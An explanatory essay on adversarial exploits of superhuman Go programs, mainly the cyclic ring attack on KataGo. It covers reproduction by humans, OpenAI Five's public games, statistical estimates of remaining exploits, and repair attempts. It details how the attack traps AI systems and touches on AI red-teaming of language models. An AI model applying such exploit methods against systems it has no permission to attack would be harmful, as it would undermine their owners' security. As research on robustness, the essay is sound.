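| Defended KataGo, 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
| KataGo, 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 |
| KataGo, 1 million visits | 41 of 50 |
| KataGo, 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

With only 50 games, the adversary's true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. The result is still remarkable because the adversary examined only 600 positions a move in these games, while KataGo examined nearly 17,000 times as many.

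The adversary trained against the defended KataGo but does at least as well against the ordinary one, so the defence didn't create this flaw, unlike the one with standoffs. The wins also don't depend on how dead stones are counted, because the adversary actually captures the ring. A LessWrong commenter who looked at the new games thought they resolved the complaint about technicalities.

More search helps KataGo up to a point. The team took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits and had it search again with 500,000. It found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time when given a billion. An adversary trained against deep searches sets traps that deep searches miss, and running a billion visits per move is impractical in a normal game.

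Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, had already won 94% of its games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary played about a million training games, roughly 2% of KataGo's 57 million. Its share of compute is larger than its share of games because generating games against a victim that searches deeply takes a lot of compute.

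Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 days, 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. That is enough to train an extremely strong ordinary Go program, since KataGo overtook two other superhuman programs in 2019 after 513 V100 days. The adversary's losses to amateurs show that it beats KataGo through an exploit, which its low training compute alone would not show.

The win rates may also understate KataGo's vulnerability, because the adversary sometimes ruined its own attack. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that an earlier version of the adversary lost to KataGo playing with 1,600 visits. In every game, the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but let KataGo escape, sometimes because its search assumed that KataGo wouldn't defend, so delaying the capture seemed safe. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but with moves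 that it might well have played anyway to finish a won game.

In the games at a million visits, Pelrine also found that the adversary had a winning position in five of its nine losses. When the team reran those positions with the more exact model of KataGo's search, the adversary found the right move in all five. If it had won those games, it would have won 46 out of 50.

### One game, move by move

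Pelrine's commentary on one win, in FAR AI's *Game analysis*, shows how the attack works. KataGo played Black, with the passing defence on and 1,600 visits per move, against a slightly earlier version of the adversary.

White opened badly. By move 9 KataGo, playing Black, put its chances of winning at over 90%, and a strong human would have been happy with Black's position too. On move 20 White began a tactic it uses in most of its games, which leaves a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards those stones were dead. White played most of its other moves close to the edges, which left Black in control of the centre.

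A human opponent might have assumed that White was playing incompetently. Pelrine suspects that giving up the centre helps the attack, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in areas where it is already strong.

On move 74, White started using its "dead" stones. Black's stones around them were joining into a ring, with White's small group inside. Over about the next hundred moves, White surrounded the ring from the outside. The ring was then trapped between White's inner and outer stones, with no safe group to connect to.

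Until White's move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The moves needed were simple, and Pelrine thinks that even someone who had been playing for only a few months might have found them, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 no defence worked, though the game continued for another 109 moves. White won by 83.5 points.

In games like this, KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99% until just before the capture, according to Wang and colleagues. By then, the game may have been lost for a long time, as FAR AI also notes on the project's home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

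The estimates aren't always so steady. In another game that FAR AI describes, KataGo played with 4,096 visits, lost a large group at move 273, and lost the game by 140.5 points. Its estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at 250, above 99% at 254, under 1% at 266, 99% at 268, and under 1% at 272. The search was probably finding the capture from some positions and missing it from others.

### Which explanations are left

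These wins weren't luck. By the ratings, the best human would have about a 2.2% chance of winning each game against KataGo with only 512 visits. Even if the adversary had the same chance against KataGo with ten million visits, which is a generous assumption, it would win 36 or more games out of 50 less than once in 10^47 matches. The team chose the best of many saved versions of its adversary, which could inflate the win rate slightly, but not nearly enough to produce these results.

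The other three explanations still fit. KataGo could have one isolated flaw in how it judges rings. The earlier attack on large groups with few liberties could be a sign of several related flaws, since it also made KataGo misjudge whether a big group was safe. But that attack failed when KataGo used search, so it might only have been a crude precursor to the cyclic attack.

The team's repeated success is also some evidence that KataGo is generally weak, but only one of its three exploits, the cyclic attack, beat the ordinary program at superhuman strength. The team found the passing attack by training against KataGo, but a few visits of search stop it. Training against the defended version then produced the cyclic attack and an exploit involving standoffs, which relied on a weakness the defence itself had created.

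The training method rewards the adversary for winning, not for finding every flaw, so once one trick wins nearly every game, the adversary gains little reward from finding another. The weakness with rings was almost certainly already in KataGo when the first adversary trained against it, but that adversary never found it because passing was enough to win. The cyclic adversary could have missed another serious flaw for the same reason, or there could be none.

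## What repeating the win adds

Pelrine's success against KataGo is more convincing than a single upset because he could beat it repeatedly. But different ways of repeating a win rule out different explanations for it.

If the same attacker keeps winning over more games, the wins weren't luck. If other people can win with the same trick, it doesn't depend on one person's rare talent or on a mistake in the first report. If the trick works under harder conditions, such as a deeper search or a big handicap, the flaw isn't limited to games where the system plays below its best. If the trick also beats other systems, the flaw isn't unique to one program, though several programs could still share a single flaw.

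Each of these results comes from reusing the first exploit, so none of them shows that a second one exists. Therefore, no number of them can establish that the system is generally weak.

### Fourteen wins in fifteen games

The press reported Pelrine's score correctly but was vaguer about his opponent. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* calls it "the KataGo system", and the person who opened the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) couldn't tell from the news which program had lost. Pelrine's opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that someone outside the research team ran on the KGS server.

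If one win favours a flaw over chance by about 40 to 1, three in a row favour it by about 64,000 to 1. Pelrine's one loss cuts the odds by a factor of about ten, which hardly matters after 14 wins. The first few games all but ruled out chance, and the rest mainly helped to estimate how often the exploit works.

Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games give a standard 95% interval of about 68% to 99.8% for the success rate of one strategy, used by one player who had studied it, against one bot as it was at the time. The interval assumes that his chance of winning was the same in every game, although a person can learn from each game while the bot stays the same. If he had won 1,400 of 1,500 games, the interval would be only a few percentage points wide, but we would know no more about KataGo's other weaknesses.

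*Human games* reports that he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. As a test of whether the bot misjudges rings, the score was therefore 15 out of 15, with an interval from about 78% to 100%. To win, the attacker must also keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

### Wins under harder conditions

Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won every time. With nine stones on the board, the bot surrounds the attacker's first small group from the start, which makes that group harder to set up. In the nine-stone game that Wang and colleagues describe, he had encircled the bot's ring by move 141 but left many gaps. The bot could easily have saved itself by making the ring safe where it was or by capturing some of the stones around it. It did neither, and resigned after move 227.

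Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions a move. KataGo was weaker at this setting than at the ten million positions where the computer adversary had beaten it, but Wang and colleagues estimate that it is already superhuman above 128, and Pelrine's opponent searched almost 800 times that many. It also used a newer network, which Wu had trained for a tournament and which was probably at least as strong as the one the adversary had learned to beat. The team reports no win rate for Pelrine at 100,000 positions, so these wins show that the trick can work against that much search but not how often.

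The earlier passing attack shows why harder conditions are worth testing separately. It had a far longer winning record than Pelrine's, but its wins came against KataGo without search, and a little search was enough to stop it. A thousand more games at the original setting would not have revealed this. The ring trick still worked against much more search, so it can't depend on shallow search.

The exploit also worked against newer versions of KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a human expert could repeat modified ring attacks against networks trained on positions of this kind. The expert was again Pelrine, as FAR AI notes for one of the attacks, so this adds a harder opponent but not a new attacker.

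### Wins by other people

Many other people have used the trick. Wang and colleagues write that Wu and others in the computer Go community independently confirmed that it works, and that humans have used it against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. A user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have repeated it against several versions of KataGo while giving the program a nine-stone head start.

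The team also put its adversary on the Go server KGS for a month, where anyone could play it, and it played more than 2,300 games. It used the ring trick to beat bots that other people ran there but lost to human novices, so outsiders reproduced both parts of the result. The server ranked it at around 17 kyu, the level of someone still learning the game. Amateur ranks in Go count down from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan.

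It is less clear how good a human has to be to use the trick. The explainer says its readers probably can't, because Pelrine was a 6-dan amateur when he was active, roughly an international master in chess terms. But in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a user reported beating a KataGo bot that searched 50 positions a move. This may be the 5-kyu player mentioned in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, who would be about ten ranks below Pelrine. The bot was probably a little short of superhuman at that setting, and nobody knows how many people tried and failed. Someone else in the thread got KataGo to abandon a large group but still lost the game, as Pelrine once did. Another user said capturing a ring was easy, but getting KataGo to build one was "another question".

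The people who repeated the win did not discover the strategy independently. One commenter on the explainer objected to its original title because a program had found the strategy, using a sizeable fraction of KataGo's own training compute, and the humans had only carried it out. The reply was that chess players also prepare with computers, and we still say that the player won. That seems fair when deciding who deserves credit. But when judging how many weaknesses KataGo has, it matters a lot that everyone learned the strategy from the same search.

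### Why fifteen wins can count as one

If you ask fifteen members of one family how they will vote, you learn much less about how their city will vote than you would from fifteen strangers. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would be equally informative.

If every pair of results has the same correlation r, and each result has variance s², then the average of n results has variance

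s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

The average of m independent results has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 15 wins and a correlation of 0.9, m is 15/13.6, or about 1.1.

| Correlation between wins | 15 wins count as | 1,000 wins count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however large n gets. At a correlation of 0.9, the adversary's 973 wins in 1,000 games against KataGo are no better evidence than Pelrine's 14 of how many different ways there are to beat it.

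The right correlation between games depends on what is being estimated. If it is how often the ring trick works, Pelrine's games are close to independent, so the 15 games count as about 15 independent trials. But all 15 test the same weakness, so they add much less to an estimate of how much of KataGo's play is unsound. Nobody has measured the correlation for this second question, so 0.9 is only an illustration, but the true figure is unlikely to be low, because he used the same strategy every time.

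OpenAI had a similar experience with a bot for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. An early version played one against one, and the company let visitors at a tournament try to beat it any way they could. They played over 1,000 games, but OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* reports only three types of successful exploit. In one, the player repeatedly drew the small computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, into a chase until there were dozens of them. The three types are a better starting point for judging the range of the bot's weaknesses than the number of games visitors won.

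### Other Go programs

Wang's team also ran its adversary against two other superhuman programs without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The 95% intervals are roughly 3% to 12% and 1% to 8%, so the two results are compatible with the same underlying win rate.

The conditions were difficult for the adversary. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 positions a move with no time limit, and ELF OpenGo searched 80,000. FAR AI explains that a weaker version of ELF OpenGo had consistently beaten several of the world's top 30 players at that setting. The adversary also planned its moves as if it were still playing KataGo, so it kept mispredicting its opponents' replies.

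Tony Wang argued on LessWrong that even a 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo clearly demonstrates a flaw in the system. Someone who scored 3.5% against the top human would have a rating of about 3245, which is in the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so winning 3.5% of games against it through general Go skill would take an even better player. But the adversary loses to weak amateurs, including Wang.

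His argument holds up when we work out how often such a weak player should win. Wang and colleagues give the formula that the European Go Federation uses for its own ratings, which are on a different scale from Elo:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − A) / (3300 − B))^7)

On this scale a 17-kyu player is rated about 400, and the world's best human would be rated about 3070. The fraction is 2900/230, or 12.6, and its seventh power is about 50 million. If ELF OpenGo were only as good as the best human, a genuine 17-kyu player would beat it about once in 50 million games.

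That number isn't reliable, because nobody has checked the formula on mismatches this extreme. But even if the true chance were as high as one in a thousand, five or more wins in 142 games would happen less than once in two million attempts. The KGS rank could also understate the adversary's strength, since the adversary played humans as if they were KataGo. By the formula, though, even a 1-dan amateur would win only about one game in 100,000.

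ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero are unlikely to have lost for some unrelated reason, such as a software fault, because Wang says that the adversary beat them by capturing rings. It won two of its games against Leela Zero by 354.5 and 367.5 points, which means that it ended up owning the entire board.

So a 3.5% win rate is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but it is a poor measure of how serious the flaw is, because the rate also depends on how well this particular adversary could exploit an unfamiliar opponent. Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero by hand, though mostly at an easier setting.

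### The objection that the attack barely transferred

Before Wang made this argument, a commenter had pointed to the low win rate against Leela Zero and concluded that the attack was about "one particular AI having issues". That was reasonable, since a trick that works 97% of the time against one program and 6% against another suggests that the second program mostly doesn't have the flaw.

Wang replied by citing the comparison to human ratings, Pelrine's win over Leela Zero, and a video in which two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudged rings in test positions. He added that these mistakes didn't prove that an attacker could reach such positions in a real game. The commenter withdrew the objection and accepted that nearly all the top Go programs shared the flaw.

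Wu, KataGo's developer, ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions by hand, and all three misjudged rings just as badly as KataGo. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* he dates these tests to around 2020 or 2021, soon after people first noticed the problem. So he knew that Go programs misjudged rings at least a year before anyone used this to beat them consistently.

In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player convincingly explains why the adversary could do so badly against the other programs even if they share the flaw. The adversary spends most of the game in a position that it should lose, and it wins only if its opponent doesn't happen to play a refutation. It learned which refutations KataGo tends to miss and left the others open. Leela Zero plays slightly differently, so it sometimes makes a saving move without detecting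 the danger. The adversary even throws away winning positions in ways that KataGo doesn't punish. Human attackers tend to close off every escape once they are winning, which works against any program with the same blind spot.

Wu thinks the blind spot arises because these networks count a group's liberties by passing totals from each stone to its neighbours. That works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way around, and the network may count the same liberties twice. He said he was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. When he edited positions to break the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared.

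Wins against such similar programs add little evidence of breadth. A win against a program built differently would be stronger evidence, and Tseng's team later beat one with a different type of network, also by capturing rings.

### OpenAI Five's public games

The record of OpenAI Five, a later Dota 2 system that played five against five, looks very different. In April 2019 it beat the world champions by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a match indicates great skill but doesn't show how the system would cope with everything human players might try. OpenAI therefore opened the system to the public for four days to learn how far it is "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten" (OpenAI, 2019).

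OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game. Most of these teams were probably losing, but some quit before play properly began and a few had technical problems. Without the abandoned games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mixes the two counts by pairing 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate.

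Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins against OpenAI Five. One of them won ten games in a row, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. That was almost a quarter of the wins. The other 28 teams had 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of them won only once.

GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. This is weak evidence that they had worked the system out, because the figure leaves out every team that never won and would look high even if all the winners had just been lucky. For example, a team that plays four games and wins one by luck has a 25% win rate.

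Luck can't explain the ten wins in a row. Even a team with a 24% chance of winning each game would win ten straight only about once in 1.6 million tries. The team consistently spread out across the map, avoided big fights, attacked buildings and used invisibility to escape. OpenAI Five handled invisibility badly and was slow to defend the structure that decides the game. This looks like an exploit, although the players may also have been very good at ordinary Dota.

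The 32 other wins are harder to interpret. A professional Thai team won the first in a 45-minute game, after 458 human defeats, and that could have been an ordinary upset by strong players. Because so many different teams won, their wins are probably less correlated than Pelrine's and might together reflect a wider range of weaknesses. But each win is much weaker evidence of any specific weakness, since nobody showed that most of these teams could win again.

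Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said that players had catalogued the system's weaknesses together and that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. The results mostly support him, because more than a handful of teams should have won repeatedly if a simple trick had been circulating. But the public had only four days to look for one, and KataGo had been available for more than three years before anyone published the ring trick.

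## Estimating how many exploits remain from those found

Several different exploits found independently are much better evidence of what remains to be found than one exploit repeated. If separate searches keep finding the same few exploits, there probably aren't many more of that kind, but if every search finds a new one, there are probably plenty left. Biologists and software engineers have two standard ways of using this idea to estimate how many remain.

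### Counting from the overlap

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a tenth of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for exploits when two teams search the same system separately.

Suppose one team finds n1 exploits, the other finds n2, and m of them are on both lists. The first team has then found a share m/n2 of the second team's exploits. If it has found the same share of all N exploits, n1/N equals m/n2, and so

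N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

If one team finds 10 exploits and another finds 8, with 4 in common, the total is about 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. Together they have found 14 different exploits, so about six remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. One fewer match would raise it to 27, and one more would lower it to 16. Statisticians often use Douglas Chapman's version, which corrects for small counts, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, and gives 18.8 here. A 95% interval runs from the 14 already found to about 27, so anywhere from zero to about 13 exploits could remain. If the lists have nothing in common, the original formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

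### The chance that the next find is new

The other method estimates the probability that the next find will be something nobody has seen. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next find is new ≈ exploits found exactly once / all finds, including repeats

This works because, if we set aside one find at random, the others will include the same exploit unless it turned up only once. The share of finds whose exploit turned up only once is therefore the chance that a random find would have been new to someone who had all the others. The next find should have about the same chance of being new.

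In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), a language model answers one question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, of which one appears eight times, two appear twice and three appear once. The estimated chance that another answer would have a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%, close to the true chance of 21% set by the researchers. They had divided this 21% among 21 unseen meanings, but the estimate would also fit a single unseen meaning that was fairly common. Many things can therefore remain to be found even when the chance of finding a new one is low.

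The estimate also needs a lot of data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that, 95% of the time, the error after N independent finds is no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

The margin drops below 100 percentage points only at 28 finds and below 10 points only at about 2,600, and nobody has that many independent exploits of a Go program. The margin is a worst-case guarantee, and the estimate is usually more accurate than that.

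Software testers can get samples that large. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to crash it. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme treats each input as an animal caught by a biologist, and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that this is useful even when the fuzzer has found no errors, because an unseen error would be a new species, so the chance that the next input triggers one can't be higher than the chance of finding any new species.

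The estimate applies only to the kind of search that produced the sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same formula to reports from people testing software before its release, because a fuzzer's inputs don't resemble how people use a program. They point out that ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

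Rings are very uncommon in normal play, so an estimate based on KataGo's ordinary games would have given it almost no chance of losing to one. That estimate would have been accurate for ordinary opponents, but it would not have helped predict what an attacker could do.

### Easy exploits and shared methods

Capture–recapture assumes that every exploit is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 100 exploits. Both teams find the ten easiest, and each team has a 10% chance of finding each of the other 90. Each team will find about 19, and they will share about 11. The formula then gives a total of about 33, a third of the true number, because the easy exploits increase the overlap and make both lists look more complete than they are.

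Shared methods have the same effect. Two teams that run the same search program may find the same ten exploits, and the formula will then give a total of ten, however many others the program can't find. Teams that divide up the work have the opposite problem, because their lists overlap too little and the total comes out too high.

Firefox had been through decades of security review when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched its code in early 2026. According to HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, the model produced 112 separate bug reports in two weeks. Any estimate of the remaining bugs based on earlier reviewers' lists would have mostly covered those their methods could find.

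These failures are hard to notice from the estimate itself. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture–recapture by estimating how many AI ag
actions were missing from logs when the true number was known. When two logs lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs. Adding a different kind of evidence, a record of the state in which the agents had left the system, raised this to 269. In a separate simulation, the logs lost slightly more of the actions that this extra record couldn't show. The intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but were hardly any wider than before. For exploits, this means that a second team is useful mainly if it searches differently.

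### How often two people find the same software flaw

An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in a popular program can keep it secret for spying or tell the developer. Secrecy is riskier if other people are likely to find the flaw too, so governments have a reason to care about overlap. The share of flaws that someone else also finds, called the rediscovery rate, is the same quantity as the overlap in capture–recapture.

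RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined a private collection of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about and the developer doesn't. CyberScoop reported that others had found about 5.7% of them after a year and 40% after 14 years. If others had kept finding 5.7% of the remaining flaws each year, they would have found about 56% after 14 years. The rate probably fell because people find the easier flaws early and the hard ones remain. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the chance of rediscovery as a measure of how hard a flaw is to find.

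Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 serious flaws reported to developers. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was 3.4% for the encryption library OpenSSL, based on only two duplicates.

Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap with RAND to different data and methods. RAND studied flaws from a secret stock and counted a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in widely used programs that many people were searching at once, sometimes for rewards, and such flaws are probably easier to find. They also counted two people as separate discoverers even if they used the same tool. That is reasonable for judging the danger of keeping a flaw secret, but it makes the rediscovery rate a poor basis for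 estimating how many flaws remain. However, people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public, so the study could only count duplicates from a short period and probably missed some.

The first version of the Harvard study gave a higher rate: people found 15% to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year, according to the Belfer Center. The researchers later found that Google's automatic testing system had generated many of Chrome's duplicate reports, and that others were repeat reports from one person. After they removed these and added newly available records, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

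Duplicates seem to be more common now that many people search for flaws with language models. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, describes independent groups using language models to find the same flaw before it was announced. Duplicates can occur because more than one person runs the same tools, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, so they don't show that these programs are running out of flaws.

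Different AI models can still produce very different lists. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a test in which the security company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects. Of 121 distinct potential issues, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three. The three lists therefore had 143 entries in total, and the Good–Turing share is 100/143, or about 70%. Because each model could list an issue only once, this is the chance that an entry on one list is missing from the other two. If the models found roughly equal numbers of issues, capture–recapture would put the total, including issues no model found, near 300.

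False alarms could make that total too high, because two models are unlikely to report the same nonexistent flaw. Bagnall says the invalid reports Samba receives all seem to be "invalid in their own ways". Echo removed the false positives it recognised, but when it then tested 55 issues the models had rated high or critical, it confirmed only 31 at high severity.

### When two exploits are the same

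Both methods require someone to decide whether two finds are the same, and that decision can change the result a lot. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared a fuzzer with an AI bug finder on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The overlap was 25% according to bug tracker records, but about 60% in dedicated tests on flaws reported since 2023. The tracker can miss duplicates because its software matches bugs by crash details, and one flaw can cause crashes that look slightly different.

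The problem is worse in AI red-teaming, where people or programs attack an AI system to find its failures, because anyone can reword a successful prompt in thousands of ways. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini attacked the same target 100 times and took 98 different paths. At least 96 of those paths appeared only once, so Good–Turing estimates at least a 96% chance that the next run will take a new path. But the target never changed, so counting the weaknesses the paths relied on, rather than the paths themselves, would probably give a much lower figure.

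Some red-teaming researchers therefore group similar failures before counting them. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses the number of clusters to measure how varied a model's failures are, and reports that models with higher error rates have more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864. The number of clusters may partly reflect variety, but a search that finds more failures will usually find more clusters even if the range of weaknesses is the same.

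Other recent work applies the statistical methods more directly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good–Turing to estimate how often a deployed system will meet conditions that its test data barely covers. Theodoro cites a study that estimates how complete language models' security audits are, treating each way of auditing as a separate capture. Another project used several language models to look for labelling errors in data, but its intervals were so wide that they were no more useful than a simple count.

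A sensible rule for developers is to count two exploits as one if the same repair would stop both. In Go, this rule can count attacks as separate even when they look alike on the board. Tseng and colleagues found that humans see variants of the cyclic attack as similar and can defend against them about equally easily, but a version of KataGo that has learned to stop one variant can still lose to another.

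### Three exploits in Go

Researchers have reported three attacks on KataGo, called the passing attack, the cyclic attack and the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. All three attacks came largely from one research group using one training method. If each is counted as a different exploit found once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next find will be new is 100%.

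But the group trained more than three adversaries. Its two main papers describe at least 16 that attack rings, plus one each for passing and gifts. If each adversary counts as a find and all the ring attacks count as one exploit, the estimate is 2/18, or 11%. If each ring variant counts as a separate exploit, the estimate is 100% again.

None of these figures is very reliable, because the searches weren't independent. Many of the later adversaries began as copies of earlier ones that already attacked rings. To encourage variety, the team started the gift adversary from an early version that hadn't yet settled on attacking rings, but another adversary started from the same version ended up attacking them anyway.

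Capture–recapture needs a second list, and Wang and colleagues have one that could serve. Drawing on discussions with David Wu, they list five things that Go programs are known to handle badly: long diagonal chases called ladders, the liberties of very large groups, some complicated openings, rings, and opponents who mirror every move. The team didn't know about the problem with rings until its own adversary had found it, so the two discoveries were independent. With three exploits on the team's list, five weaknesses on the other and one in common, the formula gives a total of 15.

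But most of the weaknesses on Wu's list aren't exploits. He had already dealt with ladders, liberty counts and the difficult openings in KataGo through special code or extra training, and mirroring wins only occasionally. If we count only flaws that reliably beat KataGo when it plays at superhuman strength, the team's list shrinks to rings and gifts and Wu's shrinks to rings, so the estimated total is two.

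Even if the three attacks had come from three independent searches, each equally likely to find any of KataGo's exploits, they would be weak evidence of how many exploits KataGo has.

| Exploits in total | Chance that three searches find three different ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

Finding three different exploits rules out there being only one, but it favours 1,000 exploits over ten by a Bayes factor of only 1.4. The best way to learn more would be for another group to search from scratch with a different method and report every exploit it found, including every time it found rings again.

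## Repairing the flaw as a test of what it was

Trying to repair KataGo can help show whether the ring attacks on it come from one flaw or many, which counting exploits can't settle. One good repair should remove an isolated flaw, but if there is a family of flaws, a variant of the old attack should still work after the repair. If the whole family comes from the network's architecture (the way its parts connect), a network with a different architecture should be free of it. If KataGo is generally weak in the worst case, attackers should soon find attacks unrelated to rings.

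A failed repair is harder to interpret than a successful one. The flaw may be hard to remove, or the repair may have been weak, so the amount of effort that went into the repair matters.

David Wu began training KataGo on ring positions in December 2022. In June 2024, Tseng and colleagues published attacks on his repaired networks, along with two repairs of their own.

### Why rings might confuse a network

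KataGo's network at the time was convolutional. In each layer of such a network, every point on the board receives information only from the points right next to it, so information from the far side has to travel one step at a time through dozens of layers. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

In his theory, the messages are running totals of liberties. If a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes a total of four to the west. In a ring, the totals can keep going around and count the same liberties again, so a ring with six liberties could look as if it had 12 or 18, and a group with that many is rarely in danger.

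The correct method would keep track of which stones it had already counted. A commenter in the same thread points out that programmers often make this mistake too, because code that doesn't record where it has been is shorter and works until it reaches a loop. Training does little to push a network toward the harder method if the easy one almost always works.

It almost always works. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games, and that top professional play produces a notable one only every few years. Posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that many of those rings survive anyway, so in those cases even a wrong count leads to the right verdict. Small rings, like the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

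The explainer's author doubted that this was a complete explanation, since KataGo solves simpler problems about surrounded groups. Wu replied that this was evidence for his view, and pointed to his edited positions, in which breaking the ring corrected the misjudgement. Whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the ring made no difference.

This is good evidence that the closed loop causes the mistake. It's weaker evidence for double-counting, because a network could misjudge loops in some other way, and Wu had not looked inside the network to check.

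### The case against self-play

The rival explanation is that self-play is at fault, because a copy of KataGo with the same blind spot neither sets the trap nor exploits the mistake. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration, so the program settles on a way of judging groups that works only in the games it tends to play. Tony Wang noted in the explainer's comments that some researchers consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable players.

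The two explanations overlap, since rings are rare in KataGo's training partly because self-play seldom leads to them. But they suggest different repairs. If the convolutional architecture causes the flaw, a different architecture might fix it. If self-play causes it, changing the architecture shouldn't help much, and there should be other flaws unrelated to rings.

One commenter combined them by imagining a network that can't recognise rings in general but can learn to defend against rings in the top left corner. When the attacker switches to the top right, the network learns to defend that corner but forgets the first one, and the cycle continues around the board indefinitely. If this is right, repaired networks should start losing to old attacks again.

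### Training KataGo on ring positions

To repair the flaw, Wu had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, playing both sides as usual. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players sent in more examples. After two months, Wu reported dramatic changes in how the network evaluated many rings, though some types seemed harder to learn.

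The repair worked against the original adversary, which never beat the December 2023 network. But when researchers trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it started winning again.

| KataGo network | Further training for the adversary, in V100 days | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 2,223 (from scratch) | 97% | Not reported |
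| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | Not reported |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% |

The retrained adversary won 92% of its games against the December 2023 network with a shallower search. It won by capturing rings but nearly always built the same shape inside them, whereas the original adversary had varied the shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect the repair left fewer weaknesses to exploit.

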